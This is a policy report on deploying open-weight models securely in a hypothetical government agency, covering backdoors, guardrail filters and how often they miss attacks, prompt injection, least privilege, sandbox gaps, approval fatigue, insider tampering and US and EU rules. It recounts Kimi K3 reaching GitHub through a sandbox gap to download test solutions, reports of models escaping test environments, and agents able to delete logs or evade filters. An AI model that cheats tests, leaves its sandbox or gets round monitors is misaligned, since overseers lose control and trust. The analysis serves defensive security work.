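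There is no public confirmation that training on classified data has begun. The Pentagon's announcements since March concern running models on classified networks. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* reported in May that newer AI companies were getting onto secret and top-secret systems in less than three months, down from 18 months or longer. In September, Vincent described the move from Anthropic's models to other suppliers' without mentioning any training on classified material. The department may have started such training without announcing it.

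Open weights would let the government do such training without giving a company's staff any access to the data. In June, Palantir announced a product that lets US agencies deploy and control NVIDIA's open Nemotron models in their own environments (Edwards, 2026, *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies*). Training in-house would remove the risk of exposing secrets to the developer, but users without clearance could still extract them from the model.

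### What the agency still inherits

A controlled training run protects well against tampering after the model reaches the agency. An outsider would have to get into an isolated network, and an employee would need a colleague's help or a careless approver. If something goes wrong, the agency can find out which data it used and go back to an earlier version of the model.

But the agency is still building on weights that somebody else trained. Fine-tuning on case summaries is unlikely to remove a backdoor whose trigger never appears in them. The agency would then put its own signature on a model that still contained the backdoor. Accidental faults can also survive fine-tuning. If the agency had started from DeepSeek-R1, training it on well-written code might improve its code in general but still leave it writing worse code whenever a prompt mentions Tibet.

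Training a model from scratch would give the agency control of pretraining too, but it couldn't afford to build one as good as the leading models. It could more realistically train a small model for a narrow job, such as sorting incoming files by subject. If the agency's own records are enough to train that model, staff may be able to check where all of its training data came from. A model that writes fluent summaries needs far more text, and most of it would have to come from the internet, which brings back the risk of poisoned data.

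## Running the model behind guardrails and monitoring

The agency's fine-tuned model may still contain an undetected backdoor even after staff have tested and signed it. Guardrails can limit what such a model does. An outsider who downloads the same weights can run them without guardrails, but an employee who uses the model through a chat window can't turn the guardrails off, because the filters and permissions are on a server that somebody else controls.

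Guardrails and monitoring work only if neither the users nor the model can change them. The model is easy to overlook, but if the coding model runs commands under an administrator's account, it can edit the filter's settings or delete its own logs. The agency should give the model its own account with few rights and keep the filters and logs on separate machines. Staff should then try to switch the guardrails off from both an ordinary user's account and the model's.

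### What each layer catches

Engineers call a series of separate protections defence in depth. If one fails, another may still prevent the harm. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of nuclear power, which relies on surveillance and emergency plans as well as on plants that normally run safely. The agency could use these layers:

| Layer | What it catches | Main cost | How staff could tell it has failed |
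|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only weight storage, with a hash check at loading | Someone swaps or edits the approved file | A few minutes at each start | A deliberately altered test file loads without an alarm |
| Input and output filters | Harmful requests, leaked secrets, suspicious answers | Harmless work held up | Planted test requests get through, or complaints rise |
| Limits on tools and files | The model opens or changes something its task doesn't require | Setting up access for each new task | The model's account can open a dummy file that should be out of reach |
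| Limits on outgoing connections | The model sends data out or fetches something | Updates and connected software stop working | A test connection from the model's machine succeeds |
| Human approval | Harmful actions that the permissions allow | Staff time and delay | Reviewers approve planted bad requests |
| Separate logs | Misuse that the other layers missed | Storage, and another copy of sensitive text | A test action never appears in the log |
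| Rollback | A bad model or setting already in use | Spare storage and rehearsals | A rehearsal takes too long or brings the fault back |

Staff have to run most of these checks deliberately, because a guardrail that has stopped working looks much like one with nothing to catch.

### How accurate are filters?

A filter is usually a small AI model that labels a request or an answer as safe or unsafe. Many are free to download, so the agency can run one on its isolated network.

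Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 of these filters on English and Chinese prompts and on answers from four models. PolyGuard 8B had the best balance on prompts, missing 9.6% of harmful ones and wrongly flagging 9.1% of harmless ones. YuFeng-XGuard 8B did best on answers, missing 10.6% of harmful ones and wrongly flagging 14.8% of harmless ones. Some well-known filters did much worse in one direction. Google's ShieldGemma blocked a lot of harmless text, while Meta's Llama Guard 4 let through a lot of harmful text. In *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 4 caught about 64% of harmful requests and 53% of harmful answers.

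Filters can do far worse on new attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten filters on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. Young suspects that the public prompts were in the filters' training data. This may not fully explain the gap, because many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research, which probably made them harder to recognise.

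How well a filter works also depends on the subject. Llama Guard 3 1B blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), but none of the Llama Guard models in Young's test caught more than 21.8% of the harmful prompts. The agency therefore has to try several filters on its own files instead of choosing one from a published ranking.

False alarms would probably be the agency's main difficulty. If a filter wrongly flagged 9.1% of the 5,000 files the agency summarises each day, staff would have to handle 455 false alarms a day. Files about violent crime might set off even more, because a filter can respond mainly to the subject of a request rather than to the answer. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S found this problem in an early version of their own output filter (*HaloGuard 2.0*, 2026). When tested on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and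 one unsafe, the filter judged both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. Further training on 106,043 examples aimed at its mistakes helped to cut false alarms by 38%.

Computing time matters less. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports typical delays of 14 to 243 milliseconds per check across 15 filters. Running even the slowest filter twice on each of 5,000 files a day would add only about 40 minutes of computing. The fastest was the researchers' own product, which wrongly flagged 26.8% of harmless text across their full set of tests.

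For some risks, a fixed rule is better than an AI filter. For example, a few lines of software can check that a summary contains no web address that isn't in the case file. This check would catch the attacker's web addresses that altered chat templates made models insert, and it wouldn't block a file just because it describes a murder.

### Do three filters catch more than one?

Suppose the agency uses three filters and each misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

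0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of attacks get past every filter, perhaps because the developers trained them on similar data. Each filter still misses 10% in total, so it also misses another 5% of its own. If those other misses are independent, the share that gets through is:

0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95)³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%

That is 50 times as many as in the first calculation, although no single filter has become less accurate. A fourth filter with the same blind spot would make almost no difference.

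Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different guardrails miss the same actions, using 560 AI agent actions that should have been blocked. Two AI models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% by itself but 1.3% when combined with one of the AI judges, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that filters also tend to miss the same requests, often ones the protected model will answer.

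The agency would therefore gain more from combining an AI filter with fixed rules than from adding a second, similar filter. But the rules have to suit the work, as the rules Yang tested missed 53% of the harmful actions in a field they weren't designed for. Yang also did not test an attacker who knew the rules and tried to get around them. A rule set's own score is a poor guide to how much it would add to AI filters. When Yang added rules for cloud systems, the rule set missed 20% fewer actions by itself, but any three of the AI judges together would already have stopped every extra action it caught.

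False alarms also add up across filters. If three filters each wrongly flag 5% of harmless files, and their errors are independent, together they wrongly flag about 14% of those files (1 − 0.95³).

### When the model can act

The summarising model only produces text, so somebody can check a summary before relying on it. The coding model works as an agent that can run commands, edit files and use other software, so a mistake can do damage before anyone has reviewed it.

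Filters designed for text may not cover these actions. Lenin and colleagues' filter, for instance, checks tool use only if it appears in the written answer. An agent also reads documents and web pages, which may contain instructions that the model follows as if they came from its user. This is called prompt injection, and anyone who can send the agency a document may be able to influence the agent this way.

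On 1 May CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents with the National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the guidance advises organisations never to give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk tasks. Under that advice, an agency shouldn't give an agent broad access to its case files, but it could still use a model with no tools to summarise them.

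The usual way to restrict an agent is least privilege, which means giving it only the access its current task requires. The coding agent could work on a copy of one project, with no passwords, case files or connection to the live system, and an engineer would review its changes before installing them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls isolating an agent's tools safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure every new capability. Staff under pressure may grant broad access to save time and forget to remove it, so the agency should regularly compare the agent's permissions with what it has needed.

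Least privilege is also the agency's best protection against an undiscovered backdoor, because it works without anyone knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour. Matsuoka points out that a model on an isolated network can't contact an outside server, whatever its weights contain, and that an agent without permission to change protected files can't delete them.

A backdoored model can still do harm within its permitted work. Limits on access would not stop it from leaving names out of summaries, or from adding flaws to a tool that staff later install on a better-connected system. The agency needs people to compare a sample of summaries with the original files, and it should review and scan code the model writes as carefully as code from an unfamiliar contractor.

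### The Kimi K3 test

A network boundary protects the agency only if it has no gaps. In August 2026 the American company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had cheated on a test of its cybersecurity skills. The test ran in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the model off the internet. Frontier had built the sandbox with Inspect, free testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute.

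Paganini (2026) explains in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* that the sandbox blocked most websites but allowed a few needed for software maintenance. One was GitHub, the code-sharing site where the test's designers had published the solutions. K3 found that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the solutions and used them.

Some reports made this sound more dramatic. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) said that K3 "broke out", but noted that the model hadn't tried to breach other companies' websites. Business Standard described a sandbox that blocked incoming traffic but let the model send requests out, which suggests much wider access than Paganini's account does.

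Ticong (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* that the AI Security Institute called Frontier's claims inaccurate and said users are responsible for configuring Inspect. Frontier said it had not meant to allow internet access. Both statements could be true, because software that can block a connection will still allow it if it is configured to do so.

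Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, concluded that K3 lacks the internal guardrails that would have stopped it from cheating. He may be right, but closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also escaped test environments in the preceding weeks, and some went on to attack real systems. It is easier to establish the fault in the sandbox's boundary, where somebody allowed a connection for convenience and so defeated the sandbox's purpose.

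The agency's isolated network could have similar gaps. The coding model may need a server that supplies software packages, and that server may be connected to something else. Frontier recommends blocking everything by default, allowing only specific destinations, and checking logs of commands and network traffic. Ticong adds that organisations should test the boundary from the model's side. An engineer could log in with the model's account and try to reach the outside world, then try again after every network change. The allowed destinations should be checked too, because data could leave through any that accept uploads.

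### Human approval

The agency can require a person to approve an agent's most consequential actions, such as deleting records, but people who see many requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure doesn't by itself prove carelessness. But Anthropic also ran a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received a dangerous command disguised as a routine request. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while an automatic checker caught 89%.

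Anthropic published these results to justify making its automatic checker the default, and paid testers may take less care than employees working on their own systems. But other research also suggests that approval is a weak safeguard. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), agents working under user-written rules carried out 148 unwanted actions, and the users had approved 133 of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them, mostly because users had switched on automatic approval. In 31 cases, the request showed a command without making its effect clear.

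Asking reviewers for approval less often should help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer who gets five requests a day will read each one carefully, but one who gets 500 will not. The agency could require approval only for actions that can't be undone or that send data off the network. Each request should state the action's effect, such as "delete 412 case files", as well as the command.

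The agency should write down in advance which actions need approval, because reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* agreed only moderately on which of 125 actions were risky. It can also occasionally insert a harmful request to test whether its own reviewers reject it.

### Logs and rollback

A log should record who asked for what, which model version answered, which files it opened and which commands it ran. It should be kept on a machine where the model's server can add entries but can't change old ones. Otherwise, if a backdoor or an intruder made an agent delete the wrong files, the agent could also delete the evidence. The log will contain text from the case files, so it needs the same protection as they do.

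If something goes wrong, the agency can switch back to the previous approved model. That may not be enough for an AI agent. Matsuoka warns that a harmful instruction can survive in the agent's stored memory, add-on tools or settings even after the weights are replaced. The agency should therefore save approved copies of all of these and restore them along with the model.

Changing the model also doesn't restore deleted files. The agency needs backups that the agent's account can't reach, because otherwise the agent may damage them along with the originals.

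### Keeping up with new weaknesses

The developer of an open-weight model can't update the agency's copy remotely. Someone at the agency therefore has to watch for reports of new problems, such as the Kimi K3.1 Pro bypass, and attackers can read the same reports.

Filters, permissions and usage limits are usually the quickest to change. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to keep such controls ready because new threats may appear before new weights do. The agency could aim to block a serious new attack within a day, switching off a tool if necessary, and take longer to test a replacement model.

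Guardrails that worked with one model may not work properly with its replacement. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines filters that read a model's internal activity and raise an alarm above a fixed threshold. After an update, the number of false alarms at the same threshold may at least double, or fall by half or more. Staff would soon complain about extra alarms, but they might welcome a drop, even though it could mean that the filter had also stopped catching attacks. The agency should retest its guardrails with known harmful and harmless examples whenever it changes the model.

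### An insider who can replace the weights

An employee with full administrative access could swap the weights, add the new file's hash to the approved list and turn off the filters, and users might not notice.

The best defence is to divide access so that nobody can both replace the weights and hide the change alone. Whoever can write to the weight storage should not be able to change the list of approved hashes, and neither they nor the server's administrators should control the logs. The server should refuse to load any file that isn't on the list. Somebody should also check the stored file from a separate machine, because a compromised server could report the expected hash regardless of which file it had loaded.

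A hash check covers the file only at the moment of loading, so an administrator with complete control of the server might still alter the weights in its memory afterwards. Restarting the server regularly from the approved file would undo such a change, but the administrator could make it again. The agency therefore also needs to limit who can log in to the server and record what they do. If the agency has only two engineers, its security office could hold the hash list and the logs.

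Some insiders can misuse the model without tampering with anything. An analyst could ask it to summarise every file that mentions an informant and learn in minutes what would have taken weeks to read. To prevent this, the model should open files only with the permissions of the person asking. If the analyst is entitled to see all of those files, the log may be the only safeguard. The security office should call anyone who normally requests 20 summaries a day and suddenly requests 2,000.

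## Meeting the rules on releasing, modifying and buying open models

An agency that has verified, tested and isolated a model may still lack permission to use it. US federal rules apply mostly to what the government buys and runs. The European Union (EU) regulates developers more directly, and it sometimes regulates the people who modify their models.

| Step | Who decides in the United States | Who decides in the EU |
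|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | The developer; no federal law requires approval | The developer, who has legal duties that grow with the model's power |
| Modifying a model | Whoever holds the weights, within the licence | The same, but a very large modification brings a developer's duties |
| Buying a model for government | The agency's purchasing officials, within federal bans | The public body, under purchasing law |
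| Running it on government systems | A senior official who accepts the security risk | The public body, with extra duties for high-risk uses from December 2027 |

### The US order against DeepSeek

On 20 October 2026 the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published an order from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) against DeepSeek. Civilian agencies may no longer buy products from the company or its affiliates and must remove any they already have.

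DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which grew out of an earlier ban on products from the Russian company Kaspersky. According to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*, an interagency council investigates a supplier and recommends action. The Secretary of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for military systems and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. The supplier has 30 days to respond to the recommendation and can appeal an order to the federal appeals court in Washington. In September, that court upheld the Pentagon's second designation of Anthropic, which was made under a different power in the same act.

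Press accounts give different dates for the DeepSeek order. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates Secretary Markwayne Mullin's letter to 26 June, but MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that he signed it on 24 July. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the Federal Register copy also has an original release date of 24 July. The ban had therefore been in force for almost three months when the public learned of it.

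Agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception. Counting from 24 July, the period ended on 22 September, which EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) notes was before the notice became public. The agencies presumably received their copies in July, but a software supplier that first heard of the ban in October was too late to ask a customer to apply.

A request has to name the product, explain why the agency needs it and describe other ways to reduce the risk. The cybersecurity agency CISA approves or rejects the request. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) adds that CISA may help agencies that can't carry out the removal alone, and that the secretary must review the order every year.

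Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that contractors whose civilian contracts contain the relevant clauses must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they or their subcontractors supplied DeepSeek products or used them in the work. They must report any they find within three business days.

The DHS order does not cover national security systems, but other rules do. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek off its systems. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* reports that Congress restricted DeepSeek in intelligence systems at about the same time. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence have also issued orders narrower than the DHS one, without giving reasons, according to Crowell &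 Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

### Which products does the order cover?

Agencies must also remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". DHS did not define the phrase, and for open weights it could cover almost anything from a direct copy of a DeepSeek model to a product only distantly influenced by one.

A product that sends questions to DeepSeek's online service is clearly covered, and one that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server almost certainly is too. The model R1 1776 is probably covered as well. Perplexity, an American company, made it in 2025 by training DeepSeek-R1 to answer political questions that the original avoided.

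Other cases are less clear. A company might train its own model on answers that R1 wrote, though the new model would contain none of DeepSeek's weights. Another might use DeepSeek's published software to run somebody else's model faster. A programmer might have asked R1 for help with a few lines of an accounting program. Each of these products was arguably "developed using" something of DeepSeek's, but removing the accounting program would not improve security.

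IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) notes that the ban on purchases covers only DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products, while the duty to remove also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology. Read literally, an agency could buy such a product and then have to remove it at once. The contractors' duties should prevent most such purchases if the contractor knows what is in the product. But most models on Hugging Face have no recorded family relationship, so an honest inquiry could easily miss that a model was derived from one of DeepSeek's.

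Congress has used a different definition. One provision bans "the DeepSeek application, or any successor application or service" from intelligence systems, with exceptions for national security and research, according to a summary by ETO, a Georgetown University project that collects AI laws. A Senate bill, S. 765, would apply a similar definition to executive agencies in general, according to CongressDocket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. An agency that downloaded the weights and ran them with its own software could argue that it was using neither an application nor a service from DeepSeek. The DHS wording covers that use, but it also covers much more than it needs to.

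A better rule would list the uses it covers: running the weights, fine-tuning them, merging them into another model, or training on their outputs. The first three leave DeepSeek's weights in the product in some form, so an investigator could look for them. Training on outputs could also pass on unwanted behaviour, but it would be much harder to prove.

### Do DHS's reasons apply to a local copy?

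Most of DHS's objections concern DeepSeek's online service and phone app. If the hypothetical agency ran DeepSeek's weights on its isolated network, DHS's objections would apply as follows.

| DHS's concern | Does it apply to the local copy? |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek keeps data in China, where the government can demand it | No, because prompts never reach DeepSeek |
| Opening an account reveals personal information and may let DeepSeek track the user | No, because nobody opens an account |
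| The iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities | No, because the agency doesn't use the app |
| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | Partly |
| The models may produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content | Yes |

The first three are good reasons to ban the online service. EconoTimes notes that DHS does not claim any federal data reached the Chinese government, but an agency shouldn't wait for a leak before it stops sending files abroad.

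DHS's evidence on malware is weak. In the passage TechRadar quotes, the department follows its warning about the models with research on the iPhone app, but flaws in an app are not evidence about a file of weights. Using safetensors files without any code from the supplier largely rules out ordinary malware, but the weights could still contain a backdoor. CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned Tibet. It tested a local copy, so cutting the connection to China would not have removed the problem.

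CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models, published in September 2025, is better evidence than anything DHS quoted about the app. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so its results apply to a local copy. In its prompt injection tests, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading US models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

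When CAISI also tried a well-known way around refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the US models did.

The hijacking result matters most if the agency wants a coding agent. It matters less for a model with no tools that only summarises files, though a hidden instruction could still distort a summary. The refusal result matters mainly to people worried about misuse, and other open models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, have the same weakness. These results are not evidence of sabotage, because a model whose developer did little safety training could get the same scores.

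CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and when the evaluation appeared, the department had already told its staff six months earlier not to use DeepSeek. This is a reason for other laboratories to repeat the tests, which they can do because the weights are public. The results are also getting old, because DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and V4.1-Flash in September. The order covers both models, regardless of what new tests might show.

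### The House report and China's response

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees proposed going much further. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published their report after a seven-month investigation. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the chairmen want to ban all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids. They would also stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on such models. These recommendations have no legal force.

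The investigators found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot. If Congress banned Chinese models and their derivatives from contract work, a federal contractor could break the rule if its programmers used an American product built on a Chinese model, such as Cursor.

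The chairmen compare Chinese models with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American phone carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 congressional warning because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to pay to remove it. The comparison is fair about dependence, since the Pentagon needed more than six months to move its classified work off Claude, even though it knew the supplier well. The comparison is less convincing about spying, because a file of weights on an isolated network can't send data out. Replacing a model is also cheaper than replacing thousands of radio masts.

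The report's strongest security argument is that a model's behaviour "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", which agrees with the research on backdoors. But that research applies just as much to American models. The report also has an annex on the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and a classified annex that outsiders can't judge. Its public announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), is titled "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models", and the report has a similar tone.

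China had already objected to the DeepSeek order. In October, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of "overstretching" national security and promised to protect Chinese companies' rights, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. The same report mentions that Beijing had just proposed its own limits on exporting certain advanced AI models. If those limits covered published weights, American users could lose access to new Chinese models even if the US government took no action.

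### Country of origin or test results?

A purchasing official can apply a ban by country of origin quickly and cheaply, without a laboratory, at least when the model's origin is clear. Such a ban also partly makes up for the weakness of tests for backdoors.

Suppose an agency thinks there is a 5% chance of a backdoor in a model whose developer has to obey a hostile government, and a 0.5% chance in another model. It runs a scanner that raises no false alarms but finds only 44% of backdoors. If both models pass, the chances fall to about 2.9% and 0.3%, so the first model is still about ten times as likely to have a backdoor. The agency's starting figures are guesses, and nobody has good ones. But as long as tests are this weak, an agency has reason to care who made the model.

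A model's origin is a poor guide to most other risks. A buyer can't use it to tell whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in a document, which CAISI could measure directly. Anyone in the world can put poisoned text online, where an American developer might collect it. A model's label may also not show which model it was built from, as with the Nemotron models based on Alibaba's Qwen. DHS named one company, although US security agencies had accused six of copying American models on a large scale. The agencies were complaining about theft, which doesn't make a model more or less safe to run.

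The compulsory testing that Amodei wants makes more sense for preventing misuse than a rule about which country a model comes from, because a dangerous American model is as useful to a criminal as a foreign one. In guidance from April 2025, the White House also told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, wherever it came from.

An agency that handles secrets should probably use both kinds of rule. It can exclude developers that a hostile government controls, then test the remaining models without treating their origin as evidence of safety. For a city library that wants a model to tidy its catalogue, the drawbacks of a ban by country would outweigh the benefits.

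### What the EU requires of open models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems people build with them. The company that develops a model and offers it in the EU is its provider. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

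Providers of open models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they have to release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information about its design and use. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement for certain commercial uses. Kimi K3.1 Pro may not qualify, since Moonshot requires such an agreement from large resellers.

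Developers of open models must still publish a summary of their training data, which gives buyers more information than many developers used to provide. The summary describes the main sources but doesn't list every document, so nobody could use it to find 250 poisoned pages.

The exemption doesn't cover models that pose what the act calls systemic risk. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The provider then has to test the model against attack, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can restrict such a model, or order its provider to withdraw or recall it. A withdrawal or recall would be hard to enforce if thousands of people had already copied the weights.

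A common estimate of training compute is:

calculations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, which uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to 3.3 × 10^24 operations of training compute, a third of the limit. Llama 3.1 405B, an older and in many ways weaker model, took about 3.8 × 10^25, which exceeds the limit. The compute limit alone would not have covered R1, though the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds.

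### Would the agency become a provider?

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Their duties then cover only the modification. For example, a company that passed that threshold by training a model on medical texts would have to document that training and those texts, but not the original developer's work.

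Take an EU version of the hypothetical agency, which fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B on its 2,000 summaries. If each example, including the case file, has 3,000 tokens and the training goes through them three times, the model processes 18 million tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 18 million ≈ 4.4 × 10^19 calculations

The main threshold, a third of the original training compute, is about 1.3 × 10^25, roughly 290,000 times what the agency needs. If the agency doesn't know how much compute the developer used, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. Even the lower figure is about 760 times what the agency needs. To cross the main threshold, the agency would have to train on more than five trillion tokens, which is more text than any ordinary public body has.

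The threshold sensibly spares the agency a developer's paperwork for teaching a model to write headings. But it measures compute, and dangerous changes can take very little. Guo and colleagues undid most of a Llama model's refusals with 100 ordinary examples. Someone who strips out a model's refusals and uploads the result would use far less than a third of the original compute, so they would have no duties under this rule. A rule based on how the modification affects the model's safeguards would cover them, though someone would have to test those effects.

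The agency could still take on duties for the system it builds. The AI Act treats some uses in policing, courts and public services as high-risk, and anyone who turns a general model into a high-risk system can become that system's provider, however little they train the model. A tool that summarises case files might count as high-risk if it helps officials assess evidence, but it might be exempt if it does only preparatory work and does not profile people. The act does not cover systems used exclusively for defence or national security.

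The agency has time to find out, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The duties for uses such as policing now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. The postponement doesn't affect the duties of model providers, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026.

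### From monitoring to proposed approval in the United States

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published a report on open weights that President Biden had requested. It concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the marginal risk of open weights and be ready to act on what it finds.

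NTIA's position was reasonable in 2024, when the best open models could do little to help a skilled attacker. The government has since collected some of the evidence NTIA wanted, including CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. But the government never decided what result would justify action, and President Trump revoked the order that called for the report in January 2025.

Three proposals in Congress would give the government power to block dangerous models. Transformer's December 2026 article "The strongest AI bills yet" reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, and that none would override stronger state laws.

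- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. For open weights, its power to block a model would be useful only if the regulator acted before publication.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. This would change most for open weights, because a developer now decides alone on a step that it can't reverse.
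- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

None of these bills is law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that haven't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A US approval system could stop an American company from publishing weights, and perhaps an American website from hosting foreign ones, but it could not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China. One copy brought into the US would be enough for people there to duplicate and share the weights.

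### Tiered release

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed tiered release, in which access to a model depends on its risks and safeguards instead of being simply open or closed. Under such a scheme, a developer could publish a model with no dangerous skills, give the weights of a more capable one to approved laboratories, and offer the most dangerous only through a supervised service. Z.ai briefly did something similar when it provided supervised access to GLM-5.3 for two weeks before publishing it. Modular training such as GRAM could one day let a developer supply several tiers from one model.

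Leaks are hardest to prevent in the middle tier. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. If 50 laboratories hold a model and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. An approved laboratory would need security close to the developer's own, which would exclude many of the small teams that open weights help most.

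The middle tier could work well for a government agency. The agency would hold the weights and keep its data in-house, as with an open model, but it would also have a contract with the developer and could expect warnings about new flaws. However, it could not freely share its modified version.

### Who pays when a modified model causes harm?

Under an open-weight licence, users usually bear any losses the model causes. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard text that lets people do almost anything with the material and disclaims liability for the results. A customer who pays for a closed model can at least try to negotiate better terms.

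A licence can't take away the rights of a third party whom the model harms. In the United States, that person would mostly have to rely on state negligence and product liability laws, and courts have not settled how these divide responsibility between a developer and someone who changed the weights. The SAFE AI Act would place more responsibility on developers. If that included harm done by copies other people had modified, few companies would risk publishing weights. But if any small modification ended the developer's liability, a company could escape responsibility for a fault in the original model.

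The EU's new Product Liability Directive is more detailed. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets injured people claim without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as its manufacturer, unless they show that the harm came from a part they didn't change. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the whole product.

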